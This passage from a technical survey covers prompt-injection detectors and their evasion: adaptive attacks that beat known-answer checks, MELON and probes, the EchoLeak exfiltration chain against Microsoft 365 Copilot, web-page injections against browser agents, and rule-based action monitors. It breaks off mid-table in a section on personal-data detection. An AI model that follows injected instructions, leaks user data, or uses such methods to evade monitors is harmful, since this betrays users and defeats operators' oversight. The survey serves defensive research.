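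Nasr and colleagues tested the second version of Protect AI's detector, which Biswas also tested in 2026. For PIGuard, they used the version its developers published in 2025. Google can update Model Armor at any time without changing its name, so the 90% figure applies only to the service as it was in 2025.

A newer detector trained on the texts from these studies would probably catch them, but MetaSecAlign's results show why that might not help for long. Its developers trained it on simulated injections and reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. The search then found new attacks that worked in 96% of cases.

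## Detectors that watch the model instead of the text

Detectors that rely only on a text's wording often miss politely worded injections. Some detectors instead check how a language model responds to the suspect text. Known-answer detection checks whether the model still follows a trivial instruction, and MELON checks whether an agent would take the same action without its user's request. Probes test the model's internal activity for signs of an instruction.

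These designs all assume that any text that hijacks the protected model will also disturb the test. To get past them, an attacker needs text that hijacks the model without disturbing the test.

### Asking for a secret

Known-answer detection uses a random string as a secret key. The detector asks a model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text. If the key appears in the output, the text passes. If the model follows an instruction in the text instead, the key will be missing and the detector flags the text. Attackers don't know the key, so they can't plant it in the text. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared several early detectors and found this one the most effective.

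The premise can fail because the protected model's task is different from repeating a key, and an injection may work on one task but not the other. In *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), injections succeeded against the open model Qwen3-8B in 265 of 500 cases when it was classifying the sentiment of texts under a weakly worded prompt. In the known-answer test, the same model repeated the key whether or not the text contained an injection, so the AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. The AUROC was about 0.98 with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo. Qin and colleagues conclude that the test measures how easily a model is hijacked, not whether an injection is present, but the Qwen3-8B results suggest that it doesn't reliably measure this vulnerability either.

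A model that resists injections makes a particularly poor detector. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested two models trained to resist injection, using each as both the protected model and the detector. Attacks optimised against this setup evaded detection 99% of the time with one model and 95% with the other. Only 4 to 5% of the attacks that got through made the model complete the attacker's task, but scores on the intended task, recognising hate speech, fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for one model and from 0.70 to 0.50 for the other.

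### Training a detector to be easily hijacked

In DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the detection model, which takes the test, so that almost any instruction in the suspect text makes it drop the key. They set up the training as a game between this model and a simulated attacker.

Let *g* be the detection model, *f* the protected model, *k* the key and *y* the answer the attacker wants. Leaving out the fixed instructions that accompany each text, the attacker looks for a contaminated text $x_c$ that makes this sum small:

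$$\ell\big(k,\, g(x_c)\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(y,\, f(x_c)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far a model's output is from a given string. The sum is small if the detection model still repeats the key and the protected model gives the attacker's answer. Jia and colleagues' attack on Attention Tracker minimised a sum of the same form. The detector's side of the game adjusts *g* to make a different sum small, where *x* is a clean text:

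$$-\,\ell\big(k,\, g(x_c)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(k,\, g(x)\big)$$

The minus sign rewards the detection model for failing to repeat the key on contaminated texts, and the other term rewards it for repeating the key on clean ones. Without that other term, the model could learn never to repeat the key and would then flag every text.

The training uses 500 summarisation tasks built from news text. In each round, the program picks one task at random as the attacker's and treats the rest as ordinary texts. It then runs ten steps of GCG, the gradient method, to find a string that joins the attacker's task to the ordinary texts and evades the detection model while hijacking the protected one. It then fine-tunes the detection model for 500 steps on the resulting attacks and on clean texts. Three rounds were enough and took about three hours on one graphics card, which would cost $0.90 to rent.

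DataSentinel missed at most 7% of ready-made attacks and flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. Liu and colleagues also attacked it adaptively, with full access to both models but not the key. They optimised each text for 50 steps against random keys in place of the real one, always with sentiment classification as the attacker's task. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks when the application had a different task, but 87% when the application's task was also sentiment classification. In that case the attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, because it is enough to alter a review so that it gets the wrong label.

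When the application's task was spam detection, the game reduced the share of adaptive attacks missed from 53% with ordinary known-answer detection to 1% with DataSentinel.

Nasr and colleagues used the same two tasks, spam detection and sentiment classification, and trained an attack with reinforcement learning to make the model do one when the application had asked for the other. The attack got past DataSentinel in every case, and the protected model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text they published blends the two tasks, so that working on the attacker's task looks like a way of doing the assigned one. The simulated attacker in DataSentinel's training could change only a short string, which came out as gibberish, so the detector probably learned to catch texts that interrupt a task but not texts that redefine it.

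*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) formally analyses known-answer detection and concludes that its design has a structural weakness that fine-tuning and adversarial training cannot easily remove.

### Running the agent without its user

Suppose a user asks an agent to list tomorrow's meetings, and one calendar entry contains a planted request to email the latest invoices to a stranger. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares what the agent does with what it would do without the user's request.

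Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON runs the model a second time on the same retrieved text, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. In this masked run, the model is asked for a summary and told to carry out any instructions it finds, so MELON, like DataSentinel, deliberately makes its test easy to hijack. If the calendar is clean, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls. If the calendar contains the planted entry, the masked run tries to send the email. When the real run tries to send the same email, the instruction almost certainly came from the calendar rather than the user, so MELON stops the agent.

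The two runs may not reach the email at the same moment, because the real run might list the meetings first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call in the real run with all of them. It converts short descriptions of the calls into embeddings and counts two calls as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. An exact comparison would fail if the two emails had different subject lines. MELON ignores the text of the model's replies, which can differ even when the actions are the same. When Zhu and colleagues included the replies in the comparison, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 17%.

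MELON raises an alarm only when a tool call in the masked run matches one in the real run. Many injections have no effect on the real run, so stopping the agent whenever the masked run makes a tool call would interrupt some users' tasks unnecessarily.

On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, four fixed attacks against GPT-4o succeeded on average 16.1% of the time without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. With no attack, MELON reduced the share of user tasks completed from 80% to 68%. It raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are justified because nobody had checked the instructions. But people ask assistants to work through their to-do lists, and an operator selling such an assistant would count the alarms as errors.

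MELON doesn't check the model's replies. Of the 66 successful attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, 73% worked through the reply and didn't need a tool, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity between the real and masked runs. If attacks have an average similarity of $\mu$ and the threshold is $\theta$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a miss to

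$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 neutral requests, this bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. The paper gives 0.018%, apparently a slip. The bound holds only if $\mu$ is above the threshold, and an adaptive attacker will try to push it below. A text that triggers the harmful action only when a real user's request is present would not trigger it with any of the neutral requests, and adding more of them would then make a miss more certain. A hundred masked runs per step would also take a lot of computation.

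Nasr and colleagues found such texts by running their search against MELON with Llama 3.3 as the protected model. Zhu and colleagues' fixed attacks had succeeded in 1.3% of cases on average in this setup. The search succeeded in 76%, although the attacking model had no information about the defence. It happened to find texts that caused the harmful tool call in the real run but not in the masked one. When the attacking model also had MELON's design and code, it soon wrote texts intended to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Human contestants produced another 69 successful injections.

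Nasr and colleagues group MELON with DataSentinel as defences that depend on a secret, which for MELON is the neutral request. An operator could keep that request private or change it often, since the four alternatives Zhu and colleagues tried all worked about as well. This would probably help only a little, because the attacker who achieved the 76% didn't know the request either.

### Reading a model's activations

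A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the state has two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A harmless email produces the state (0.2, 0.9), so the total is 0.4 − 0.9 − 1 = −1.5, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of about 0.18. An email with a planted instruction produces (1.5, 0.4), for a total of 1.6 and a score of about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the second email. Real states contain thousands of numbers, and training sets the weights using labelled examples.

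An attacker who rewords the planted instruction until the state is (0.6, 0.4) lowers the score to 0.45, and the email passes. This helps the attacker only if the model still follows the instruction in that state. If the model follows instructions only when the first number is large, evading the probe makes the attack fail. If the first number merely tends to be large when a text contains an instruction, the attacker can evade the probe and still get the model to follow the instruction.

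PIShield, by Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), is a probe on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model reads the suspect text once without generating any output, and the probe takes as input the model's internal state at the last token, which combines information from all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 20,000 texts, half of them with an inserted instruction, and kept the layer that did best on held-out examples. No layer worked well in a version of Llama that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which supports their view that the probe detects something models learn from that training.

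They compared PIShield with other detectors on four sets of short texts and two sets of long documents. In the long documents, the attack was a planted request, repeated three times, to give a wrong answer to the user's question. Where two results differ, the table gives the range.

| Detector | Harmless short texts flagged | Harmless long documents flagged | Attacks missed in long documents | Seconds per text |
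|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 1–23% | 13–22% | 69–89% | 0.012 |
| Prompt Guard | 10–93% | 33–35% | 0% | 0.012 |
| PIGuard | 0–3% | 0% | 100% | 0.013 |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% | 0% | 0.753 |
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0.033 |

DataSentinel caught every attack in the long documents only because it flagged every document. It was trained on short news items, so length alone may make the detection model fail to repeat the key. Zou and colleagues trained PIShield on texts of up to 10,000 words, which probably explains much of its advantage on these documents.

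PIShield's low false-positive rate depends on the kind of text. The probe is meant to detect any instruction in the data, whoever wrote it, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions may trigger it. The rate could therefore be much higher on work email than on these test sets.

Zou and colleagues tested PIShield against an adaptive attacker with full access to the model and the probe. They ran 100 steps of GCG on each injected instruction, optimizing it to lower the probe's score and still make the protected model follow it. PIShield missed 0 to 2% of the resulting injections. The researchers suggest that the two aims conflict, as they would if following an instruction required the state that the probe detects. But GCG usually runs for five times as many steps, and DataSentinel also did well against a short GCG attack before failing completely against one that used reinforcement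 learning. Three of PIShield's developers had also worked on DataSentinel, so it is a little surprising that they relied on such a similar test.

### Predicting whether an injection will work

BASIS, the system that Qin and colleagues built, uses attention instead of activations. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that each spread a total weight of 1 over the tokens read so far. For each head, BASIS adds up the weight on the developer's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and on the untrusted data, $S_{\text{data}}$, and calculates

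$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}}+S_{\text{data}}}$$

If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the instructions, 0.3 on the data and 0.1 on formatting tokens, $\rho$ is 0.67. If an injection shifts the first two weights to 0.2 and 0.7, $\rho$ falls to 0.22. Two linear probes use these ratios. One estimates whether the data contains an injection, and about ten heads are enough on Qwen3-8B. The other estimates whether the model will follow the injection, which takes 100 to 300 heads. BASIS rejects a text only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

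The extra probe is there because many injections fail. With the most basic prompt for sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections and classified the text as intended. A detector that rejects every injection would have blocked all 322. BASIS blocked 12.4% of them, and only 1.6% of the 500 attacks got past it and worked. With the two most careful prompts, no attack worked even without a detector, and BASIS let almost everything through. Some operators will still prefer to reject failed attacks, because a blocked attempt also alerts them that someone is trying.

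When the task was only to detect injections, BASIS and Attention Tracker both had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six open models that Qin and colleagues tried. Jia and colleagues' adaptive attack defeated Attention Tracker, an older attention-based detector, so a perfect score on ready-made attacks is weak evidence that BASIS would withstand an attacker who adapts.

Qin and colleagues ran adaptive tests on one model, one task and one prompt, with 50 attacks in each of four conditions and full access for the attacker. They used GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent text through repeated selection. GCG was most effective when aimed at the probe that predicts success. Of the 50 attacks in that condition, 45 worked on the undefended model and 12 of those also got past BASIS, a success rate of 24%, compared with 0.6% for ready-made attacks. With only 50 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from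 about 14 to 37%. In the other three conditions, BASIS blocked every attack that worked on the undefended model.

BASIS rejects a text only when both probes flag it, so an attacker needs to evade only one, and GCG succeeded against the weaker of the two. Rejecting texts based on the injection probe alone would remove this weakness, but it would also bring back the unnecessary rejections that BASIS was designed to avoid.

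### Cost, access and what the attacker must know

| | DataSentinel | MELON | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | One query to a second model per text | About double the agent's model costs | One reading by a second model (PIShield) or almost nothing (BASIS) |
| Access the operator needs | An open model to fine-tune | The agent's tool calls | The internals of any open model (PIShield) or of the protected model (BASIS) |
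| Harmless texts flagged | 100% of long documents | 9.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks | 0–2% of long documents (PIShield) |
| What the successful attacker had | Repeated feedback from the system | Repeated feedback; knowledge of the design raised success from 76% to 95% | Full access to the model and probe (BASIS) |

Developers who rent the model they are protecting can't use BASIS. They can use MELON, and its masked run can happen at the same time as the real one, so it increases cost more than latency. But MELON is only useful for agents, because it compares tool calls and a chatbot without tools makes none.

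DataSentinel and PIShield can also guard a rented model, since each can run on a separate open one. Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel with one protected model, and it missed at most 1% of the attacks optimised against four others. But the shared premise is less reliable when the detector runs on a separate model. A large protected model may understand and follow a subtly worded instruction that hardly affects an eight-billion-parameter model, and a probe on the smaller model would then have little to detect.

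The attackers who tested PIShield and BASIS had more access than those who beat MELON but used weaker methods, so the bottom row of the table doesn't show that probes are harder to beat. A fair comparison would run the search and the human contest from the twelve-defence study against the probes.

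## Detectors as one layer in Copilot and browser agents

Researchers usually test a detector alone or with one other safeguard. Commercial assistants combine it with several others, so an injection the detector misses may still fail at a later stage. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and Teams and answers questions from the user's mail and files, had at least three such safeguards in 2025. Researchers got past all of them that year with a single email.

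### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on June 11 under the name EchoLeak. It is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to email an employee, who didn't have to click anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with other material, instructions in the email could make Copilot send confidential information to the attacker's server.

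*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that should have prevented this. A classifier for "cross-prompt injection attempts" checked incoming content for instructions aimed at Copilot. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The browser's content security policy, a list of approved sites, blocked images from anywhere else. The classifier missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, as many of the successful injections did in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The other two safeguards were fixed rules. The link filter missed some forms of link, and the list of approved sites was too broad.

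A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so anyone who knows about a gap can use it until someone fixes it. The researchers could therefore work on one layer at a time and then combine their findings.

The attack could expose anything Copilot retrieved for the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a news report on the flaw, lists the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats as sources. Copilot can open only what its user is allowed to open, but this did not help because the injected instructions ran with the user's access. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5.

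Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025 on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft now strips certain links and embedded images from external content, and reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a chain can work in a commercial product, but not how often it would. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which seems too strong for a demonstration without known victims.

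A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's browser, so a browser policy like Copilot's would not have applied, and a company monitoring its employees' machines might not have seen the leak. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

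### Microsoft's account of its defences

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, July 2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem. The article does not mention EchoLeak.

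The first layer is meant to keep the model from following instructions in outside text. Besides writing system prompts carefully, Microsoft uses Spotlighting, which puts random delimiters around untrusted text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it in a different alphabet. Microsoft also uses the system prompt to instruct the model not to follow commands in text marked this way. Spotlighting makes injection less likely but doesn't guarantee protection, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past it more than 95% of the time.

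The second layer is Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft uses and sells to developers. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Security staff can compare its alerts with others from the same company.

The remaining layers are meant to limit the harm from injections that succeed. Customers can label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarise them. Microsoft also blocks known ways of getting data out. It began doing this for images after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported that Copilot could leak data through them. Some actions need the user's approval. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

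EchoLeak used a link that the rules did not cover, which shows a limit of the deterministic layers. A rule that removes links of a certain form protects only against that form, so someone has to think of every route in advance. Microsoft writes that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and blocking the whole class, and that it had also blocked "certain untrusted links".

Microsoft has disclosed more Copilot flaws since. It describes CVE-2026-42824 as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, and says it has fully mitigated the flaw. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also requires no action from customers. Readers cannot tell from either label whether an injection classifier failed. Microsoft now advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems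 that contain it.

### Injections from real web pages

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and fills in forms for its user. Its job is harder than Copilot's in one respect, because anyone can publish a web page. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser.

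They started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a classifier or search patterns had flagged as suspicious. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained a real injection, and the team kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes. After further checks, 32,187 remained, and the team added 6,488 injections from an earlier benchmark. The team left the wording of each injection unchanged but rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy. Each attacked page has a matching copy that lacks only the injection, so a detector cannot succeed by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

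The collection excludes any injection that both the classifier and the patterns missed. That may be why 96% of the injections are worded as explicit instructions and only 4% are indirect or stealthy. Attackers on real websites may also be blunt, but a collection assembled by detectors can't show whether they are.

Agents read pages in different ways, so each page comes in four views: the HTML source, a simplified text version in Markdown, the accessibility tree that screen readers use, and a screenshot. For the three text views, each cell in the table shows the share of attacked pages caught, then the share of harmless pages flagged. The first figure is calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that Chen and colleagues report (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real).

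| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1% | 94% / 7% | 92% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14% | 97% / 15% | 96% / 14% |
| Jev 1.13 | 92% / 14% | 86% / 12% | 90% / 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4% | 77% / 4% | 77% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 67% | 94% / 69% | 97% / 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 1% | 16% / 6% | 14% / 5% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, the team's own detector, has 0.8 billion parameters and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the large commercial models. It had a considerable advantage because the team trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the other models received only a written detection policy.

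The training uses the twins directly. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, it adds one that depends on the logits *f* of the attacked page $x^+$ and its clean twin $x^-$:

$$\lambda \,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)}\big)$$

The margin *m* is 0.5, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the attacked page gets a logit of 2.0 and its twin gets 1.8, the logarithm is 0.85. If the twin gets −1.0 instead, the logarithm falls to 0.08. Because the two pages are otherwise identical, the detector can reduce the penalty only by responding to the injection.

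The view affects which attacks a detector misses, even though every view contains the full injection. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that assign the agent a new role, claim to offer it tools or override its preferences, but by only four points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. Checking several views can catch more attacks. The open model GPT-OSS caught 74% in its best single view and 88% when an alarm in any of the three counted, though this would also combine the false alarms from all three. On screenshots, a separate version of BrowseSafe-Guard did about as well as the text version did on Markdown, while GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score dropped from 78 to 38.

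The results are much less informative about languages. The pages are in dozens of languages, but nearly nine in ten injections are in English, often on a page in another language. The test set contains only 18 injections in Korean and four in Hindi, too few to give a useful detection rate for either.

Some models that recognised an injection when asked to look for one still followed it when asked to do a task on the same page. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. The judge, another language model, counted any movement toward the injected instruction as following it, including an attempted tool call or a change of tone. The attacker reached the actual goal far less often.

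### Revising an injection after each failure

Chen and colleagues first ran the original injections against seven agents. Only 0.5 to 4% succeeded, counting an attack as successful only if it met the attacker's whole goal. They then used BrowseSafe-Adapt, a program that revises an injection after each failure. It places the injection in a copy of the page, runs the agent and checks the agent's answer and any changes to files, messages or accounts. If the attack failed, one language model identifies why from the record of the run and another rewrites the injection. The program may change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. It also keeps an archive of earlier attempts, grouped by strategy, and periodically restarts from the best of them.

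With up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, the share of tasks where at least one attack worked rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95% against the other five agents. The newest models in the detection test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were not among the targets.

The program's success rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Some goals only require a false or manipulated answer, while others require the agent to take an action that changes something, such as sending a message. Against Sonnet 5, the program achieved 41% of the answer goals and 8% of the action goals. Against GPT-5.5, it achieved 81% and 29%.

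The team also put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector checked each page in Markdown and substituted a notice for any page it flagged.

| | Without detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User tasks completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

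The detector blocked 95% of the original injections, which would look excellent in a static test. If each attempt had kept its initial 1.4% chance of success, about 10% of attacks would have succeeded within eight tries. Instead, 60% did, because the attacking program used its failed attempts to improve later ones. With the detector in place, 848 of the 862 successes came on pages it had let through.

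The detector wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean pages, and the share of user tasks completed fell by a similar amount, 6.6 points. Each task in this test was built around one page, so an agent that reads several pages per task would probably lose more tasks to false alarms.

Users can't rely on noticing that something went wrong. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task.

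The attacker could restart the same task and read each response, as in Nasr and colleagues' search. The owner of a malicious web page could probably do this only with their own copy of the product.

### What developers report about repeated attempts

Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, show that indirect injections succeed more often when the attacker has more attempts. In coding tasks attacked with Shade, an adaptive testing system from the security company Gray Swan, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures as results for the model and does not say whether a detector was also running, so it is unclear how much of the resistance comes from the model's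 training.

The failure probability rises more slowly than their description of it as climbing "toward certainty" suggests. If the attempts were independent, at least one of a hundred would succeed in 99% of cases, but in the test 37% of cases withstood all hundred. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, success rose faster than independent attempts would predict. A customer therefore can't calculate the success rate for ten attempts from a developer's figure for one, so the developer has to measure both.

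### Training against an attacker who also learns

If a detector only delays an adaptive attacker, a developer might instead train the protected model on attacks that adapt. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending agent against each other. Both started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The agent uses tools to work through a task, and the attacker can insert text into several of the tool results. The attacker can adjust each new insertion based on what the agent has done since the last one.

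The attacker's reward depends on reaching its goal. The agent gets 1 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 for failing the task safely, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task. Its average reward is then

$$1.2\,S - 0.8\,A - 0.2$$

where *S* is the share of tasks completed safely and *A* is the attack success rate. An agent that refuses every task scores −0.2. The original Qwen model, with *S* at 0.40 and *A* at 0.41, scores about −0.05. Refusing everything is therefore a worse strategy than not training at all, which matters because a model can easily become safe by becoming useless.

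Each side also trained against earlier versions of its opponent, so that the agent would not lose its resistance to old attacks. In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues ran the evolved attackers against two stronger models. They kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely and trained the agent to imitate those runs.

On 1,187 adaptive test cases, the attack success rate fell from 41.3% for the original model to 25.8% after the contest between attacker and agent, and to 0.2% after the final stage. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Training on fixed attack templates alone lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only to 31.0%, though it cut that of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%.

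A separate comparison of four versions of the agent shows how much the adapting attackers contributed. All four imitated the same stronger models on the same number of examples. They differed in whether the agent had first been through the contest and whether the examples came from runs under fixed attacks or the evolved attackers. The table gives the success rate of adaptive attacks against each version.

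| Agent before the final stage | Examples under fixed attacks | Examples under evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After the contest | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Training against adaptive attackers clearly helped in this test, both in the contest and in the choice of examples. The trained agent also held up reasonably well against repeated attempts. When four of the evolved attackers made two attempts each, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases. An attacker from a new round of training against the finished agent succeeded in at most 0.6% of cases.

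But all these attackers were built from the same Qwen model as the agent, and the agent had trained against similar ones. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, the success rate was 37.4% for the original model, 15.8% after the contest and 14.1% after the final stage. The final stage barely reduced successful attacks here, though it had almost eliminated them in the main test. It may have taught the agent to resist one family of attackers more than adaptive attacks in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different attackers could expose weaknesses that theirs missed.

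They also measured how much feedback helps the attacker, using the original Qwen model as the target instead of the trained agent. With full feedback, 38.75% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker could see neither the agent's actions nor its own earlier attempts, the rate fell to 29.57%. When it kept its own history but did not see how the agent's behaviour had changed, the rate was 36.82%, close enough to the full-feedback rate that the difference could be chance. Hiding all feedback would therefore have stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks on this model.

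### Limits on what the agent may do

A program outside the model can check each action against fixed rules before the action takes effect. For example, when a user asks an agent to summarise the day's mail, the rules might let it read mail but not send anything outside the company. If an injection in one of the emails then makes the agent try to forward invoices to an outside address, the program blocks the action, however the email was worded.

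Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to computer security in the 1970s. A reference monitor is a component that checks every access, that attackers can't alter, and that is small enough for people to verify. Biba's integrity model adds the rule that a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise sensitive actions. In the example, the agent would lose the right to send files as soon as it opened a stranger's email, until the user gave permission.

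Several research systems take this approach. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools and inputs are allowed, and developers can add it to an existing agent. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, but developers have to rebuild the agent around it. CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it is designed to stop when they tested it under attack on AgentDojo. Their agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and CaMeL nearly tripled the number of tokens used.

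Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which had also made detectors look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an attack written to get around it. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. Averaged over three runs on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. With the adaptive attack, the rate was 2.6%.

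The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed ones, so it was probably weak, and this result is only mildly reassuring. The team wrote one attack template by hand and did not use the kind of automated search that had beaten the detectors. A weak model may also fail to carry out a complicated injected plan that a stronger one could. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with their hypothesis that such rules are harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish it.

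The rules can also be wrong. In Progent, a language model may write them, and an attacker might try to influence that model. Systems that track trust usually treat everything the user enters as trusted, including text copied from a malicious page. Rules that are too strict prevent the agent from doing its job, and an attacker can exploit any harmful action the rules permit.

Limits on tools also don't help when the attacker only wants to change the agent's answer. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt test with the detector in place, 91% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 67% of those that had to change something. EchoLeak needed no tool for sending data, because the information left through an image in Copilot's reply. A rule against sending mail would not have stopped it, so the program that checks actions also has to control what the application loads when it displays an answer.

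## How personal-data detectors work and where they miss

Attacks like EchoLeak are meant to extract private information from an application, so many developers also scan the model's answers for personal data. Toolkits such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can run the same checks on users' messages and retrieved documents.

Suppose a support worker pastes this note into a chatbot: "Marta Lindqvist phoned from 212-555-0147 about a payment on card 4417 1234 5678 9113." A detector should find the name, phone number and card number before the note reaches an outside service. It might use hand-written rules, a model trained to recognise names, or a generative model that lists the personal data in the note.

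### Three ways to read one note

Presidio is an open-source library for finding and removing personal data. Microsoft engineers maintain it, though it isn't an official Microsoft product. It runs recognisers that each detect one type of personal data, and Microsoft Presidio's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the method each one uses. The card recogniser looks for a pattern of 12 to 19 digits and then applies a checksum. The phone recogniser combines a pattern with custom logic and nearby context words. Names don't follow a fixed pattern, so Presidio passes the text to a separate language-processing library, by default spaCy, and collects the names it returns.

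Developers can also use spaCy alone. Like the encoder in Prompt Guard, its entity recogniser reads each word in the context of its neighbours. It learned from labelled examples to predict which stretches of text are people, organisations or places, whereas Prompt Guard scores the text as a whole. In the note, it would probably label "Marta Lindqvist" as a person, since both words are capitalised and come before a verb. It has no labels for phone numbers or card numbers, so it would leave both in the note.

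To detect personal data with a generative model, a developer writes a prompt that names the types of data to find and asks for a list of matches in a fixed format such as JSON. A program then finds each listed item in the text and removes it. The model doesn't need a rule to recognize an unusual phone number, and it can use the whole sentence as context. But it generates the list one token at a time, so it may skip an item, give it the wrong type or miscopy a digit. If the JSON is invalid, the program may not be able to read any of the list.

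### A check digit for cards, but not for names

Almost all credit card numbers follow the Luhn formula, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*. The last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others. The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and adds together the digits of any two-digit result. The number passes if these results and the undoubled digits add up to a multiple of 10.

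The card number in the note comes from a worked example by Ground Labs, a company that sells software for finding card data:

| Digits | After doubling where required | Sum |
|---|---|---|
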